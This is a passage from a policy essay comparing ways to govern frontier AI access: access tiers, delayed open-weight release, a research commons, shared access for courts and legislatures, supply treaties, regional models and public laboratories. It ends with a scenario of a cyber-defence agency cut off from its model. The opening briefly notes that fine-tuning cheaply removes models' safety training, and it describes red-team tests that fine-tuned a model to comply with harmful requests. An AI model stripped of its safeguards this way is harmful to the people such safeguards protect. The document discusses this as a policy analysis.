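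The scheme is also stricter than it looks, because one of its rules could apply to almost every open-weight model above Tier 1. If testers show that they can remove a model's safeguards, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier. Enough fine-tuning can defeat any known safeguard, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200.

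Kimi K3 would probably belong in Tier 3, because it can attack weakly defended networks by itself. The Kenyan university would then have no lawful way to download it, although the weights are already on the internet. For future models, the scheme would need developers in China to cooperate. Regulators might also not agree on the tiers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an earlier proposal to tie openness to demonstrated safety, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

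### Waiting until defences are ready

Developers could instead publish the weights last, after giving defenders a head start. Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, describes how it would do this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Trusted defenders would query a new model first, to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could fine-tune it to build protective tools, and safety researchers could study its inner workings. The public would then use a monitored version. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported doing so.

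Customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers without having a copy of its weights. The company could still watch what they did and cut off their access. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows worse misuse than a service that only answers questions.

The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It did not have to decide for Inkling. After four outside organisations tested the model and the company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The decision would be harder for a frontier model, and a company earning good money from the monitored stage would have a reason never to move past it.

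Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for whether a delay would help. Chosen defenders put protection in place at an average rate of μ times a year. Attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere at a rate of λ, and the developer publishes the weights after τ years. If both rates are constant and independent, the chance that the defenders finish first is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

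In the earlier example, a bank took four months to install a fix after a new closed model arrived, and a hospital took ten. An open-weight equivalent appeared after five months. Treating these times as averages gives yearly rates of μ = 3 for the bank, μ = 1.2 for the hospital and λ = 2.4 for the open-weight equivalent.

| Delay before publishing the weights | Bank protected in time | Hospital protected in time |
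|---|---|---|
| 11 days, as with Kimi K3 | 8% | 3% |
| Six months | 52% | 28% |
| One year | 55% | 32% |
| Weights never published | 56% | 33% |

After six months, further delay adds very little protection, because attackers probably have a substitute by then. The hospital would gain more by working faster. If it cut its ten months to five, a six-month delay would protect it 45% of the time.

Defenders' odds look worse in biology because, as Amodei argued in Anthropic's July reply, defences can take years. If a defence against an engineered virus took three years on average and attackers still found a substitute for the developer's model in five months, defenders would finish first only 12% of the time, even if the developer never released its model. Improving those odds would require other developers to wait too.

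Commey also shows that withholding a model can hurt defenders more than sophisticated attackers. An intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small charity has to wait for the public release. But unskilled criminals often have no other source, so they gain most of what a release offers.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, delayed release in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 8% of combinations with a narrower range and 32% with a wider one. Commey's formula is more useful than the percentages, because a developer could estimate how fast defenders work before choosing a release date.

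### A publicly supported research commons

Under tiered access and delayed release, companies still build the frontier models. Konwinski wants a "research commons" that would bring together people from universities, industry and public bodies, and give them frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the budgets of the largest companies. He hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards designs and alignment methods that the companies overlook. This is plausible for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but a small budget won't help with ideas that only work at large scale.

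Asawa and Gonzalez care most about who can advise the public. The nonprofit institutions they propose would do frontier research and train researchers and policymakers. These institutions would not always publish weights or a company's most valuable secrets. Patents are one precedent, because an inventor gets temporary protection in return for explaining the invention. An AI developer might similarly disclose a training method to the institution immediately and to everyone else two years later.

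These institutions would observe models from the inside, as assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI do now, but public rules, not the developers, would determine which researchers got access and when they could lose it. A developer could refuse unless the law backed those rules.

Asawa and Gonzalez admit that the frontier companies once had similar aims, before the cost of research led them to create for-profit businesses. They want governments, companies and philanthropists to guarantee the new institutions permanent funding. That would remove the need for investors, but donors can have interests too. Marin, for example, relies on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife.

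Current AI, a nonprofit partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, has $400 million committed to building a "public option for AI", according to Willison (2026). Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every four days in the third quarter of 2026. Current AI's first survey of open-source AI describes 421 products in detail, including 266 software tools and 85 models but only 20 hardware projects. A commons could build on plenty of existing software, but it would have to buy its chips from the same suppliers as other developers.

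If the commons did produce a frontier model, it would have to decide whether to publish the weights, just as a company would, so it would still need something like tiered access or a delayed release.

### Frontier access for courts and legislatures

A state can give its legislators, judges, auditors and regional governments frontier models as good as the executive's without giving the public access, and it can buy those models from several developers. This would address Forethought's concern that a head of government might have better AI than everyone meant to check their power.

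If a president's staff used AI to draft 300 emergency orders overnight, a court studying them unaided could take months, and officials would have carried them out by then. With an equally capable model, the court's clerks could find the most doubtful orders by the next afternoon. Equal access would not work as a check on military systems such as drones, because judges have no use for them. Legislators would instead need the right to inspect those systems' instructions and records.

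Each institution would need its own contract, budget and accounts. Otherwise the executive could read the court's questions or cancel its subscription. The developers would still build and change the models, but no branch could cut off another's access through routine administration of the service.

The executive could still use an export order to cut off the other branches' access to a model. The Commerce Department is part of the executive, and its June order would have cut off any court or congressional office that used Anthropic's two models. Congress could exempt itself and the courts from such orders, or Congress and the courts could keep an open-weight model on their own machines. Neither measure would help much if one party controlled every branch and neither Congress nor the courts wanted to check the president.

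### Guaranteed access between states

Countries that depend on foreign models could ask for guarantees like those states already negotiate for energy and defence supplies. Woodward and Rogoyski want producer governments to publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first and offer a remedy if they break the agreement. Importing countries could also seek a right to buy a fallback. A producer would keep the model available to allied cyber-defence agencies and people responding to attacks even when it restricted general access.

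The producer's government could still stop the model, but would have to give reasons and advance notice. A treaty would probably contain an exception for national security, which is the ground a government would use in a case like the June order. The duty to give notice might therefore be more useful than the promise of access. A month's warning would let a hospital or ministry move to another model.

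Britain's recent experience shows that informal ties are not enough to secure access to new models. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that Washington had asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute, and dropped the request in October. The institute had worked with its American counterpart on the Kimi K3 assessment only months before. If a request can interrupt such a close partner's access, other countries should expect theirs to be less secure.

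A worldwide agreement looks unlikely for now. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules (Linford, 2026, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for such rules. Washington may still make bilateral deals, as it did with the UAE over chips, but a country needs something to offer in return.

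### Regional models and public laboratories

Countries could share the cost of building a frontier cluster instead of relying on promises. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the European Union's joint supercomputers and to a UAE-financed machine in India that runs on American chips. They estimate that a frontier cluster costs $3–5 billion, so ten countries would pay $300–500 million each for the first one. The countries would then have to keep paying to keep up with the frontier, and agree on where to put the cluster, what data to train on and who could use the model.

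The members would share the power to build models, although the United States could still limit their supply of chips. If the cluster stood in one country, that country's government could cut the others off from it, so each member should hold a copy of the finished weights in its own country. Carnegie's Compute Coalition, a different kind of pooling, would attract companies' data centres to democracies without giving those democracies a model of their own.

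The public and national models built so far are more modest. A Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group of British companies is building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, for release in late 2026, though that computer is far too small to train a frontier model.

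The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed an international network of independent, nonprofit, publicly funded laboratories in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023. They would study how to make AI safe and how to defend against dangerous systems. Having several laboratories would avoid a single point of failure and make it harder for one government or director to seize the results.

Governments have since built part of this. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Kenya and other countries launched a network of AI safety institutes, which collaborate on testing methods. The institutes evaluate other developers' models and do not train frontier models of their own. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI designs.

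A network of laboratories that held frontier weights would be harder to protect, because every laboratory with a copy would be another target for thieves. Any laboratory could also publish the weights against the wishes of the others. The members could require a vote before release, but they would have to trust one another to respect the result.

### What already works below the frontier

In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated institutions, published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a map of nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen based it on 36 interviews and on case studies that three organisations wrote about their own work. They conclude that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but working alternatives exist everywhere else.

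The first half of that conclusion is sound, given the dominance of Nvidia and TSMC and the small scale of pooled training so far.

The second half is true if "working" means that people use a system for a real purpose. One of the map's case studies at the data layer is OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways for people to learn from data without taking a copy. This gives data owners more say over who uses their data, though the user could still be a large AI company. AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* describes how Common Crawl, which archives the web, asked people to suggest sites in neglected languages. A pilot with the African research community Masakhane found more than 28 million new pages.

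Models and applications offer good examples too. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds te reo Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

Vance-Law and Bligen add that the alternatives do not depend on matching frontier models. The cassava model supports this, as does Common Crawl's work, in which a simple program that counts short sequences of text identified languages better than large GPT-class models, at far lower cost. Restricting tools like these would not make the world safer, and most would fit comfortably in Tier 1.

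But working alternatives do not always displace the dominant companies. Anyone can rent servers and run an open-weight model, yet three closed providers still took 88% of large American companies' AI spending in the 2025 survey. The best open-weight models, which sit just below the frontier, come mainly from a few Chinese companies, so their development is concentrated too. Fully open models are rarer still. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The map is therefore stronger evidence that people can build useful AI without the largest companies than that those companies have lost much power.

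### Comparing the proposals

The table assumes that each proposal works as its supporters intend.

| Proposal | Limits concentration? | Survives a foreign cut-off? | Allows withdrawal of a dangerous model? | Admits independent evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access tiers | Little at the frontier | Only for models users have downloaded | Yes, in Tier 3 | Yes, as a condition of Tiers 2 and 3 |
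| Delayed open release | Yes, after publication | Yes, after publication | Only before publication | Yes, before and after |
| Research commons | Spreads knowledge more than control | Yes for its own models, no for borrowed access | Yes, unless it publishes the weights | Yes, this is a main purpose |
| Access shared among institutions | Within one state | No, if the suppliers are foreign | Yes | Yes, if auditors are included |
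| Access treaty | No | Yes, if the producer keeps its word | Yes, perhaps after notice | Only if the treaty covers them |
| Pooled regional model | Among the members | Yes, until it needs new chips | Yes, if the weights stay secret | If the members agree |
| Network of public laboratories | Yes, if they build models | Yes for laboratories holding the weights | Yes, if every laboratory complies | Yes, across laboratories |

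### A cyber-defence agency loses its model overnight

Suppose a medium-sized country's cyber-defence agency uses a closed American model to investigate attacks and look for flaws in the software that runs the power grid. Then the developer closes all foreign accounts on the US government's orders.

A treaty with an exemption for defenders would have kept the agency's account open. A treaty with only a notice period would have given it time to prepare. Access tiers would not have helped. The agency would easily have qualified for Tier 3, but those models run on the developer's servers, so it would have lost them along with everyone else. If the tiers had also stopped developers from publishing strong open-weight models, the agency would have had a worse fallback.

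Under delayed release, the agency would keep any weights it had already downloaded but lose its early access to newer models, which are the most useful for finding unknown flaws. Sharing access with the country's courts and parliament would not help if they all used American suppliers. A Chinese service might still be available, but the agency would be unwise to send it a list of weaknesses in the power grid.

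A regional model would keep running if the agency had its own copy. A research commons or a network of public laboratories probably couldn't supply a replacement that night, but its staff could have tested the fallback in advance and warned the agency about the jobs the fallback did badly.

Woodward and Rogoyski's advice would have prepared the agency best for the first morning, because it would have had an open-weight model stored on its own machines, enough servers to run it, and staff who had regularly practised the switch. The investigations could have continued, since Hugging Face did a similar job in hours with GLM-5.2. The search for flaws in the grid would have suffered more, because even Kimi K3 is much weaker than the best closed models at that kind of work.

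The stored model would also become outdated. If the cut-off lasted a year, the agency would need newer weights, and a regional project or a negotiated exemption would start to matter more than the stored copy.

An agency that had made no preparations could still download Kimi K3 if the download site remained open. Downloading the 1.56 terabytes at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours, but buying enough chips to run the model could take months. Until the chips arrived, the agency would have to rent servers, quite possibly from an American cloud company.
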